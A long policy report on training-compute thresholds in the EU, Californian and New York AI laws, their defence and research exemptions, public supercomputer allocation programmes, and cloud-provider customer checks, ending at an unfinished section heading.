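| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, exceeds the European threshold 94 times over and the Californian one more than nine times.

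California's fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company above the compute threshold has duties but faces no fine under that provision. The law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

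SB 53 has a gap for people who modify someone else's model. To be a frontier developer, a person must have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations of their own, so a company that downloads a very large open model and removes its safety training with a few hundred dollars' worth of compute does not qualify. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. The company's modification would have fallen below that threshold too.

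Before the New York law took effect, legislators replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test and cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The governor signed the changes on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The EU also amended its AI Act in 2026, through the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator). The package banned some uses of AI but did not change the 10^25 figure.

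The two state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). OpenAI has proposed writing the state rules into federal law and then overriding state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This would keep a compute threshold but make the federal government responsible for enforcing it.

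### The American order of 2023

The United States briefly had a national threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and about the safety tests they ran on them. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips running at 16-bit precision.

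President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). None of the three current laws has a separate compute threshold for biology.

### What the defence exemptions leave out

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, gives the current wording of Article 2(3). The Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers a private contractor's systems as well as an army's.

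The word "exclusively" matters most for large language models. If a company offers one model to hospitals and to an air force, it still has to test the model and report serious incidents, although the Act does not cover the air force's own use. But a defence ministry that trained a model solely for choosing targets would not have to notify the Commission or give it test results, however much compute the training used. A machine running at the speed El Capitan reaches on the low-precision HPL-MxP test could pass 10^25 operations in about a week.

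Article 2(3) refers to AI systems, while the compute threshold applies to models, the trained components inside those systems. This difference probably matters little for a ministry that does not release its model, because the same paragraph preserves member states' powers over national security and the duties on general-purpose models apply to those that reach the EU market.

*Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives legislators' reasons for exempting defence and national security from the EU's AI Act. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state, so the EU had little authority to regulate it. For defence, legislators considered public international law a more suitable framework. Under that law, states that joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether new weapons would be lawful. But each state does its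 own checking and need not publish the result, so outsiders learn much less than they would from a civilian developer's reports.

The national-security part of the exemption is more contested. Negotiators settled its text in the last stage of their talks. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay on the legal site Verfassungsblog, argues that it contradicts earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could narrow it. The essay also notes that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act covers. If an intelligence service and a police force use the same model to search for a suspected terrorist, the Act's rules may apply only to the police.

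California's SB 53 has no general exemption for military AI. A frontier developer with Pentagon contracts must still publish its safety framework, although it may redact passages to protect national security. The law does exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have to assess whether its model could help a criminal make a nerve agent, but not whether a lawful military operation that uses the model could kill more than 50 people. SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal contract, and states have little power to regulate the federal government anyway.

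### What the research exemptions leave out

The EU AI Act exempts systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", in the wording of Algolia's *Article 2*, a searchable copy of a late draft. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on any model before its release. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market are not "general-purpose AI models" under the Act.

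Suppose a university trains a language model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP to study how such models learn. The EU AI Act does not apply if only researchers use the model, and only for that study. If the university then offers the model to the public, it becomes a provider and must meet the duties for systemic risk. The Act is harder to apply to a company's unreleased models. It arguably covers a model once staff use it for ordinary work, but probably not the research and testing before then.

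Legislators wanted to protect scientific freedom and avoid slowing research. Without an exemption, a laboratory might need lawyers before it could run an experiment, even if nobody outside ever used the result. But the exemption also means that regulators learn little about a model while its developer could still easily change the design.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that supplies computing power to the state's researchers. California has no such exemption, but few universities would need one, since reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation.

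### How biology and weather models compare

The best-known scientific models use far less compute than frontier language models. The table uses their developers' published figures. The weather estimates assume 40% utilisation, and the Evo 2 estimate uses the formula for language models.

| Model | Published details | Training FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, weather and air quality, 2024 | 32 A100s for about two and a half weeks | 6 × 10^21 | 0.06% |
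| GraphCast, weather, 2023 | 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips for four weeks | 9 × 10^21 | 0.09% |
| AlphaFold 2, protein shapes, 2021 | Total compute | Under 10^23 | Under 1% |
| ESM3, protein design, 2024 | Total compute | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11% |
| Evo 2, DNA, 2025 | 40 billion parameters, 9.3 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22% |

GraphCast would need about 1,100 times as much training compute to reach the European threshold, and Evo 2 would need four to five times as much. But more compute alone would not bring either model under the rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, the EU's definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality" and a wide range of distinct tasks. California's definition has a similar test, so a model that only predicts the weather would meet neither definition, whatever its size.

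This is sensible for weather, where a better forecast doesn't endanger anyone. Biology is harder, because a specialised model might help someone alter a virus. The 2023 order's lower threshold of 10^23 would have covered the two largest biology models in the table, ESM3 at 11 times the threshold and Evo 2 at 22 times, but Evo 2 came out a month after the order was revoked. AlphaFold 2 would have been below the threshold.

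Even the lower figure was a crude test of biological risk. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data to make misuse harder. A version trained on those viruses could have used the same training FLOP. A regulator would probably learn more about biological risk from a rule about training data than from a rule about compute.

Ordinary simulations also fall outside the thresholds because they do not train a model. A nuclear weapons simulation running on El Capitan at the machine's HPL speed would perform 10^25 operations in about 64 days, but these would not count towards the threshold in any AI law.

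### Better algorithms, distillation and inference

Critics of thresholds object that a fixed amount of compute produces a better model every year. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. If that rate has continued since the EU AI Act became law in August 2024, performance that then took 10^25 FLOP, the Act's threshold, now takes about 9 × 10^23. The range of halving times gives figures from 2 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^24, all below the threshold.

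Two models support the objection. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model that took 3 to 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in 2025. It trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens with 32 billion parameters active per token, which took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Both were among the strongest open models of their time, and their main training runs used less than half the compute that triggers the European presumption.

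Meanwhile, growing budgets push other models over the threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models from 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP. A threshold meant for a few of the most advanced models can therefore cover an outdated model while missing a newer, better one.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from a large training run without counting its compute. DeepSeek improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba by training it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. If these averaged 5,000 tokens, producing them would have taken about 3 × 10^20 FLOP and one pass of training about 8 × 10^20, together roughly a ten-thousandth of the European threshold. Qwen's original training, at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, counts towards the new model's total, but R1's training does not.

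New York's legislators saw this problem. Their original bill, as published by the New York State Senate, defined "knowledge distillation" and covered some models made this way. The final law follows California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and no longer has a separate category for distilled models.

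The thresholds do not count inference. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer. If the user lets it reason for a million tokens, it uses 1,000 times as much compute and may solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong, but its legal status does not change. This matters more now that developers sell agents that work for hours. The compute used to generate text during reinforcement learning does count, which partly offsets the gap.

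### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Few other measures are available early enough. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that EU legislators expected companies to know in advance when they would cross the threshold, because large training runs take a lot of planning.

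The reply is strongest for the EU, where regulators can correct mistakes in both directions. A company whose model is above 10^25 can contest the presumption by showing that the model lacks the relevant capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact, and it can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. Designation could bring a model like R1 under the rules, but only if officials noticed it and had the staff to assess it.

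California has no such second step. It classes a model as a frontier model based solely on whether its training used more than 10^26 operations, regardless of what the model can do. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, how simple it is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on the first two criteria, but outsiders can verify it only roughly because they seldom know a model's size, training data or chip utilisation.

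Few models with public compute estimates exceed California's threshold of 10^26 operations, so the state's rules burden few companies, but they depend heavily on dangerous abilities appearing first in the largest models. That assumption is reasonable for new abilities but weak for those a year or two old, which models trained with less compute may already have.

### The American pre-release framework of 2026

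The federal government now decides which models to examine by testing what they can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order contains no FLOP figure and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

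Only part of the process is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not learn the result. The law firm Cooley's briefing *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasted the secret benchmark with the EU's public criteria. Developers in Europe can estimate whether training a model will take 10^25 FLOP, but those in the United States may have to wait for an official's decision.

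The government finished the framework in August but did not publish it. Sources told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this leaves out the open Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some open-model developers also feared that the exclusion might lead customers to prefer products that appeared to have government approval.

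Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare. He had made the case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a think tank that strongly opposes the administration. His main evidence is the order of events. On 12 June, ten days after the president disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July it received approval for a broad launch.

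These events show that the government can hold back a model without a licensing law, though it may not do so every time. The secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether it does. Lawfare had noted in another article that "voluntary" means less when the federal government is also the developer's customer.

Testing a model's abilities avoids several weaknesses of a FLOP count. It could catch an efficient or distilled model, and testers could let the model reason for as long as an attacker would. But this test measures only hacking, so it would miss a model that is dangerous only in biology. The public also cannot check whether officials apply it evenly. The Congressional Research Service warned that developers might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

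The EU exempts military AI from oversight by the civilian regulator, whereas the American order puts a Defense Department agency in charge of assessing civilian models. Three days after signing the order, President Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. The agencies must ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable, but no outside regulator checks their work against a compute threshold.

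## Public supercomputers and who may use them for scientific AI

Most scientific AI falls below every training-compute threshold, and researchers do much of it on machines that governments bought. Governments influence this work by deciding who gets time on those machines, a process called allocation. A public body sets the rules on who may apply, asks experts to review proposals, grants a number of hours and attaches conditions. Allocation affects scientific AI more directly than export controls or thresholds do, but it does little to constrain anyone who can afford to rent chips elsewhere.

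### One application to INCITE

The INCITE programme is the main route to Frontier at Oak Ridge and Aurora at Argonne, two exascale machines that the US Department of Energy opens to outside scientists. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) puts INCITE's share at up to 60% of the available node-hours on each machine (a node-hour is one node used for one hour). Another 10% to 30% goes to the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

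Suppose a university team wants to train a language model on hospital records in 2027. Under the call from INCITE, its application would go as follows:

1. The team asks for a little discretionary time, adapts its software to Frontier and measures how well it runs.
2. Between 8 April and 15 June 2026 it submits a proposal. This explains why the work needs such a large machine and declares any sensitive or export-controlled data.
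3. An international panel ranks the proposals on scientific merit and potential impact. Staff at the computing centres separately check that each team can use the machine efficiently.
4. A committee of programme and centre managers chooses the winners, mainly on potential impact. It expected to announce them in November.
5. Every institution on the team signs a user agreement before its researchers can log in.
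6. The team reports on its progress and credits the programme in its publications.

INCITE awards last one to three years, but teams must apply for renewal each year, and the program does not extend projects beyond their approved term. Researchers outside the United States may also apply, regardless of who funds them.

INCITE expects most awards to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours. Each Frontier node has four AMD MI250X GPUs with a combined 16-bit peak of about 1.5 petaFLOP/s, so at 40% of peak one node-hour provides about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP. Some of the models discussed earlier would need the following amounts:

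| Model | Training FLOP | Frontier node-hours |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, weather | 9 × 10^21 | 4,100 |
| DINOv3, vision, final run only | 0.9–1.8 × 10^23 | 41,000–82,000 |
| Evo 2, DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1 million |
| DeepSeek V3, language | 3.3–4.0 × 10^24 | 1.5–1.8 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, language | 9.4 × 10^26 | 430 million |

A single large award would therefore be enough for the final training run of any of these models except GPT-6 Astra, whose training would occupy all of Frontier for about five years.

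Smaller grants are also useful. Silvia Crivelli, for example, won 200,000 node-hours of Frontier time for work on clinical language models that could help monitor public health, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) Program*. On the same assumptions, that much time could be enough to train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 7 trillion tokens.

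### How Europe divides its machines

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership between the EU and European states, buys supercomputers and places them in member countries. Under its 2021 founding regulation, the EU gets a share of each machine's time equal to the share of the cost it paid, up to 50% for the largest machines and 35% for mid-range ones. The host countries allocate the rest. The Czech centre IT4Innovations, for example, reserves 35% of its Karolina machine for EU calls.

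Scientists who want to train a model can apply through EuroHPC JU's call for AI in science, which promises six months of access starting within a month of each cut-off date (EuroHPC JU, 2025). Reviewers judge excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan. INCITE applicants, by contrast, wait at least six months between the deadline and the start of the award year, a long time when a model can be out of date within a year.

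Companies can get separate access through the AI Factories, which are supercomputing centres with staff who help users develop AI. Bayern Innovativ, a Bavarian innovation agency, describes a fast lane for projects of up to 50,000 GPU-hours and a separate route for larger ones. Both are free for start-ups and small companies. DINOv3's final run took 61,440 GPU-hours, so it would be too large for the fast lane. Ordinary commercial users of EuroHPC machines pay market prices and are limited to 20% of the EU's time on them.

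### The main programmes in late 2026

| Programme | Who supplies the compute | Scale | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, US | National laboratories and technology companies | 297 projects at 369 institutions | Laboratories, universities, companies |
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, US | Federal machines and donated cloud time | Over 400 research teams by August 2025 | University researchers and teachers |
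| EuroHPC, including AI Factories | Machines that the EU and states own | 30,324 GPUs in October 2025, and 27,104 on the way | Researchers, public bodies, small companies |
| AI gigafactories, EU | Consortia led by companies | Seven planned, for about €30 billion | Researchers, start-ups, industry, public bodies |
| AI Research Resource, UK | Universities of Bristol and Cambridge | About 6,500 AI chips in mid-2025 | Researchers, start-ups, public bodies |
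| IndiaAI Mission | Private cloud companies | Over 38,000 GPUs in late 2025 | Start-ups, researchers, students |
| China | National centres and commercial clouds | No reliable public total | Researchers, start-ups |

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double American scientific productivity within a decade. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) reports that a $293 million funding call in March drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reports that the department added $159 million for larger projects in October. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 of these projects, so they average about $13 million each.

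Other totals for Genesis are much higher. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) puts the programme at $5 billion, and the department counts $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from its partners. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors. At $2.50 an hour per chip, $2.5 billion would rent about 114,000 H100s for a year, while Frontier's 16-bit peak equals that of about 15,000. The contributions will provide less computing than that because they include software, but companies may well be supplying more of the programme's AI compute than any one public machine does.

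NAIRR has had much less money. In 2023 a federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years, and in January 2024 the National Science Foundation began a pilot using existing federal machines and donations from companies. In May 2026 CNAS was still asking Congress to spend significantly more.

Europe plans to rely on companies for its largest sites, called gigafactories. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) defines a gigafactory as a facility that can handle very large AI models from development to large-scale inference. The EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and member states must at least match that. A consortium pays the rest and all the running costs. For €4 billion of equipment, the EU would pay at most €680 million and receive 17% of the computing time. The European Commission planned to open the call in the first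 quarter of 2026. According to Xinhua, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was still describing the seven gigafactories as a plan in November.

European machines can also take years to arrive. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* lists the governing board's decisions, including its choice of a supplier for LUMI-AI in Finland, published in August 2026. In November the board cancelled a tender for a supercomputer for industry and approved the launch of a new one.

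Britain's main machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. In its 2025 compute roadmap, the government promised to expand the national computing resource twentyfold by 2030. India subsidises time on private companies' GPUs, which has brought the price down to about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The programme's five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.2 billion, also pays for datasets, training and start-ups. China has national supercomputing centres, and its local governments issue vouchers that cover part of a company's cloud bill. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in 2025.

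### The gap between academic and industrial compute

Governments and universities once owned most of the largest AI machines. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset, companies' share of computing performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models also rose, from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, when its models were on average 29 times as large as academic ones.

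EuroHPC is one of the biggest public programmes, but it has far less computing power than a single leading AI developer. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) lists a total of about 57,000 GPUs that EuroHPC had running or on order in October 2025. Even if each were as powerful as an H100, together they would equal about 3% of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using two months later. Wood puts the purchase budgets for EuroHPC's machines at €1.23 billion in total, while the hardware in xAI's Colossus alone cost $7 billion.

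National systems are smaller still. Norway's public machines supplied 4.98 million GPU-hours in 2025 to nearly 750 projects, some of which used only CPUs, according to Sigma2's *Strong growth and new milestones in 2025 set the course ahead*. By comparison, Meta's DINOv3 project alone used about 9 million GPU-hours.

How much the gap matters depends on the field. Weather researchers can train a leading model with a small fraction of one INCITE award, but researchers who study the behaviour of frontier language models cannot train one. If INCITE gave its entire yearly share of Frontier to one model, training would use about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, just over California's threshold and about an eighth of GPT-6 Astra's total. These researchers have to work with smaller open models or depend on access that a company can withdraw.

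### What public access has produced

EuroHPC granted more than 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects in five years (EuroHPC JU, 2025). According to a study for the European Commission, quoted in a Council of the European Union document, EuroHPC was "particularly effective" at giving researchers, industry and the public sector access to supercomputers. Public supercomputers were also used to produce several of the models described earlier, including the brain-imaging models on JUPITER, the atmospheric models on Frontier, and TESSERA, which involved many small runs on Isambard-AI.

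The number of projects indicates demand for computing time but not how much science gained from it. Without their awards, some teams would have used other machines or answered their questions with smaller models. A better test would compare the publications, models and later users of teams that narrowly won time with those of teams that narrowly missed it. INCITE and EuroHPC could support such a study because both have expert assessments of their applicants.

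Genesis is too new to judge by its results. One project team plans to simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in 24 hours, and another plans to apply AI to the design, licensing and operation of nuclear plants.

### Publication, secrecy and foreign researchers

Public programmes use price to encourage openness. A company can keep its INCITE results secret if it pays the full cost of the computing time. EuroHPC requires most users to share what they learn, but exempts small companies doing private innovation work. The EU may also give developers of frontier models free computing time if they make the models widely available.

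Openness can conflict with safety in biology. A normal INCITE award provides enough computing time to train a DNA model the size of Evo 2, and a team could include the viruses that Evo 2's developers left out of its training data. If INCITE then expected publication, it would encourage the release of a model that could be dangerous. EuroHPC's governing board defines the details of its open-science rules, so it could make an exception for such models.

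US export law adds another condition. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even inside an American laboratory. A Chinese student at Oak Ridge might therefore need a licence to read a controlled simulation code. Basic research intended for publication is mostly exempt, which gives universities a further reason to keep their work open.

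INCITE asks applicants for the export classification of any controlled software and warns that its centres cannot guarantee zero risk to sensitive data. European access depends mainly on where a user is based. The EU's share of time goes to users in member states and associated countries, although the board can admit others. Cineca's *EuroHPC Projects* warns applicants that centres may add their own restrictions.

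### Whether EuroHPC machines are civilian

EuroHPC rules have never limited its supercomputers to civilian use. The 2021 regulation required their use to "focus on civilian applications", which still allowed other work, and its preamble accepted cybersecurity projects with possible military uses. The EU could also request direct access, without the usual competition, for cases it considered essential to its security and defence.

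The version in force since 20 January 2026 no longer contains the words about civilian applications, and the preamble to the amending regulation contains no explanation for the change. The machines must still mainly serve publicly funded research, public-sector applications and innovation by small companies. A defence ministry is part of the public sector, so it could now plausibly apply through the ordinary route. For gigafactories, the board must also set specific access rules for security-related projects.

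The source of the money matters as well as the rules on the machine:

| EU programme | Position on military work |
|---|---|
| Horizon Europe, research funding | Civil applications only, with an exception for one scheme that supports young companies |
| Digital Europe, the largest EU contributor to EuroHPC | Has supported dual-use projects explicitly since December 2025 |
| AI gigafactories | Legislators want them to become "key infrastructure" for AI in defence technologies |

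*Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2025) contains all three positions. A physicist with a Horizon Europe grant must therefore still do civilian research, while a company with dual-use funding from Digital Europe need not, even if both use the same machine.

The exception to the Horizon Europe rule is already in use. Science|Business' *Starting this month, the EU innovation agency can support dual-use and defence* reported that the European Innovation Council had opened a €100 million scheme for defence companies, the first under Horizon Europe. The Commission's proposals for the budget after 2027 would go further by putting digital technology, space and defence into one European Competitiveness Fund. If governments agree, that fund could pay for both supercomputers and their military users.

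### German civil clauses and American laboratories

More than 70 German universities have a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), a commitment to do research only for peaceful or civilian purposes. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986. The clauses are hard to enforce because the German constitution protects each scientist's freedom of research, and because nobody can be certain that an image-recognition model will have no military use.

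German state governments disagree about civil clauses. Bremen requires its universities to have one, North Rhine-Westphalia dropped its legal requirement in 2019, and Bavaria banned them in 2024. A computer scientist in Bremen and another in Munich could thus apply for time on the same EuroHPC machine, but only the one in Munich could propose a military project without breaking university rules. A civil clause covers only the people at one institution, so it would not stop a defence company from using a machine in the same city.

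American laboratories accept both weapons work and open science but run them on separate machines. Livermore uses El Capitan for classified weapons simulation and a smaller machine of the same design, Tuolumne, for open science. Los Alamos will do the same with Mission and Vision. At Oak Ridge, Frontier is open to federal agencies, including the Pentagon, but the computing centre's rules prohibit classified information and the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The rules do not prohibit other unclassified defence research, such as work on airflow around aircraft.

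Using separate machines for open and classified work protects secrets better than a civil clause could, and scientists doing open research know which system they can use. But a laboratory can move a machine from one use to the other. Los Alamos transferred its AI supercomputer Venado to a classified network in 2025, after researchers had used it for open science.

### How much influence the hours buy

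Supporters of public compute argue that a government that supplies computing time can steer research towards safety and public needs. Genesis directs its projects towards 33 national challenges, and Britain gives its AI Security Institute priority on the national supercomputers. Reviewers also see a project before it begins, which few regulators do. A panel could ask what data a biology model will be trained on and refuse computing time for dangerous data, even if the run would need little compute.

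Neither INCITE's nor EuroHPC's published criteria include such a check. Their reviewers assess merit, impact and readiness, so a well-designed but hazardous project could score highly unless a reviewer happened to object. Adding a safety question would take little effort, but it would not stop a team with its own money. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, such a team could rent 256 H100s for ten days, as much as DINOv3's final run used, for about $150,000.

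Critics say public compute is too small, which is true for frontier language models but mostly wrong for scientific ones. No programme in the table could train a rival to GPT-6 Astra without giving up nearly all its other work. Gigafactories could partly change this. If all seven had about 100,000 chips each, the size the Commission has discussed, and the EU paid its full 17% in each, its share would be about 119,000 chips, twice the number of GPUs EuroHPC had running or on order in October 2025.

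Public money for AI also goes to the companies that already dominate the market. All of EuroHPC's 30,324 GPUs came from Nvidia or AMD, and chip suppliers may join the consortia that run gigafactories, subject to safeguards against conflicts of interest. A team that uses donated credits to build its software around one company's cloud may have to pay that company when the credits run out. The EU's terms give it some protection, because it will either own its part of the equipment for at least five years or have a guaranteed right to buy computing time. India's government does not acquire any machines through its subsidy.

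The worry that science will be drawn into defence is better founded than it was a few years ago. The first Genesis projects cover national security as well as energy and basic science (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026), and the nuclear weapons agency NNSA is taking part. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office diverts research funds to it (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). European rules now permit more military use, but this does not show that military users have displaced scientists. EuroHPC's board already has to monitor the EU's computing time by type of user. If it published the hours that went to defence, scientists could see whether they were losing time to military projects.

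## Cloud providers and chip features as points of enforcement

Public supercomputer operators review each project before it starts, while commercial cloud companies often require little more than a name and a payment method. Some researchers want governments to make cloud companies check their customers more thoroughly, and some want to build checks into the chips. Cloud companies can already count the chips a customer uses and close the customer's account, but they usually do not know what the customer is computing. Software can roughly locate a chip, but nobody yet makes an AI chip that reliably counts its own operations for a regulator or stops working without a regulator's permission.

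### What a cloud company can see

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute would require cloud companies to establish who is renting large numbers of AI chips, as banks must already do with their customers. The cloud company would ask for the customer's identity, owners, key staff and purpose, and could compare the answers with records it already keeps for billing and fraud detection.

| Subject | What the company's records show | What they leave open |
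|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment details, and owners if the company asks | Whether the customer is acting for someone else |
| Amount of compute | Type and number of chips, hours, electrical power | How much arithmetic the chips did |
| Kind of job | Network traffic and memory use, which can suggest training | The model, the data and the purpose |
| Results | How much data leaves the building | What the data contain and who uses them |

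Cloud providers bill for chip-hours, so they can only estimate bounds on the FLOP a customer used for training. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak would need 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York. At 40% of peak, it would need 70 million. If a customer has used 10 million H100-hours, the provider can therefore rule out a run of that size on its own machines, even at 8 bits. If the customer has used 50 million, the provider would have to ask how efficiently the chips ran and whether they all worked on one model.

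Software can help by identifying what kind of job is probably running. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, researchers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and activity inside the chips. But even at that accuracy, many warnings would be false if training runs are rare. If 500 of a company's 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it would flag 475 training runs and 475 other jobs, so half of its warnings would be wrong. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their work.

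Power use alone is even weaker evidence that a computer is training an AI model. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. A climate simulation can draw the same power, and no published study reports how often other work would be mistaken for AI training.

To learn more, a cloud company would have to read the customer's code or data, which carries the privacy risks described earlier. Confidential computing may avoid these risks. The work runs in a sealed part of the chip that even the chip's owner cannot read, and the chip can sign a statement about what ran there. A developer could then prove, without revealing the model, that it had carried out a safety test. The taxonomy rates this as needing more research for AI, partly because the GPU versions it reviewed did not cover jobs spread over many chips. The same technology can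 also hide a customer's work from the cloud company.

### Proposed reports and the present law

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that cloud companies add up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data, and act when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold. If the threshold were 70 million H100-hours, warnings at 25% and 50% would come at 17.5 million and 35 million. A customer that split 70 million H100-hours equally among five companies would use 14 million at each and trigger no warning, so the companies or a regulator would have to combine their records. The taxonomy rates know-your-customer (KYC) checks as near-term rather than ready now mainly because they need this coordination.

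Scientific AI would rarely trigger such a warning. The final run of the vision model DINOv3 used less than 0.1% of 70 million hours, and training the DNA model Evo 2 would take about 2%.

President Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those customers' large AI training runs. The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not completed them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The taxonomy overstates the order's value as evidence that reporting by cloud companies is workable, because the customer rules never took effect.

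The main customer checks now in force come from the remote-access export rule of November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires foreign data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership by parties in China and other embargoed countries. The rule is narrower than the know-your-customer (KYC) proposals. For example, once an operator in Malaysia has established that its customer is French and is not acting for anyone else, it has little reason under the rule to ask what the customer is training.

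The EU, the United States and Britain still rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. The taxonomy found no independent technical system for checking those figures in any of the three.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

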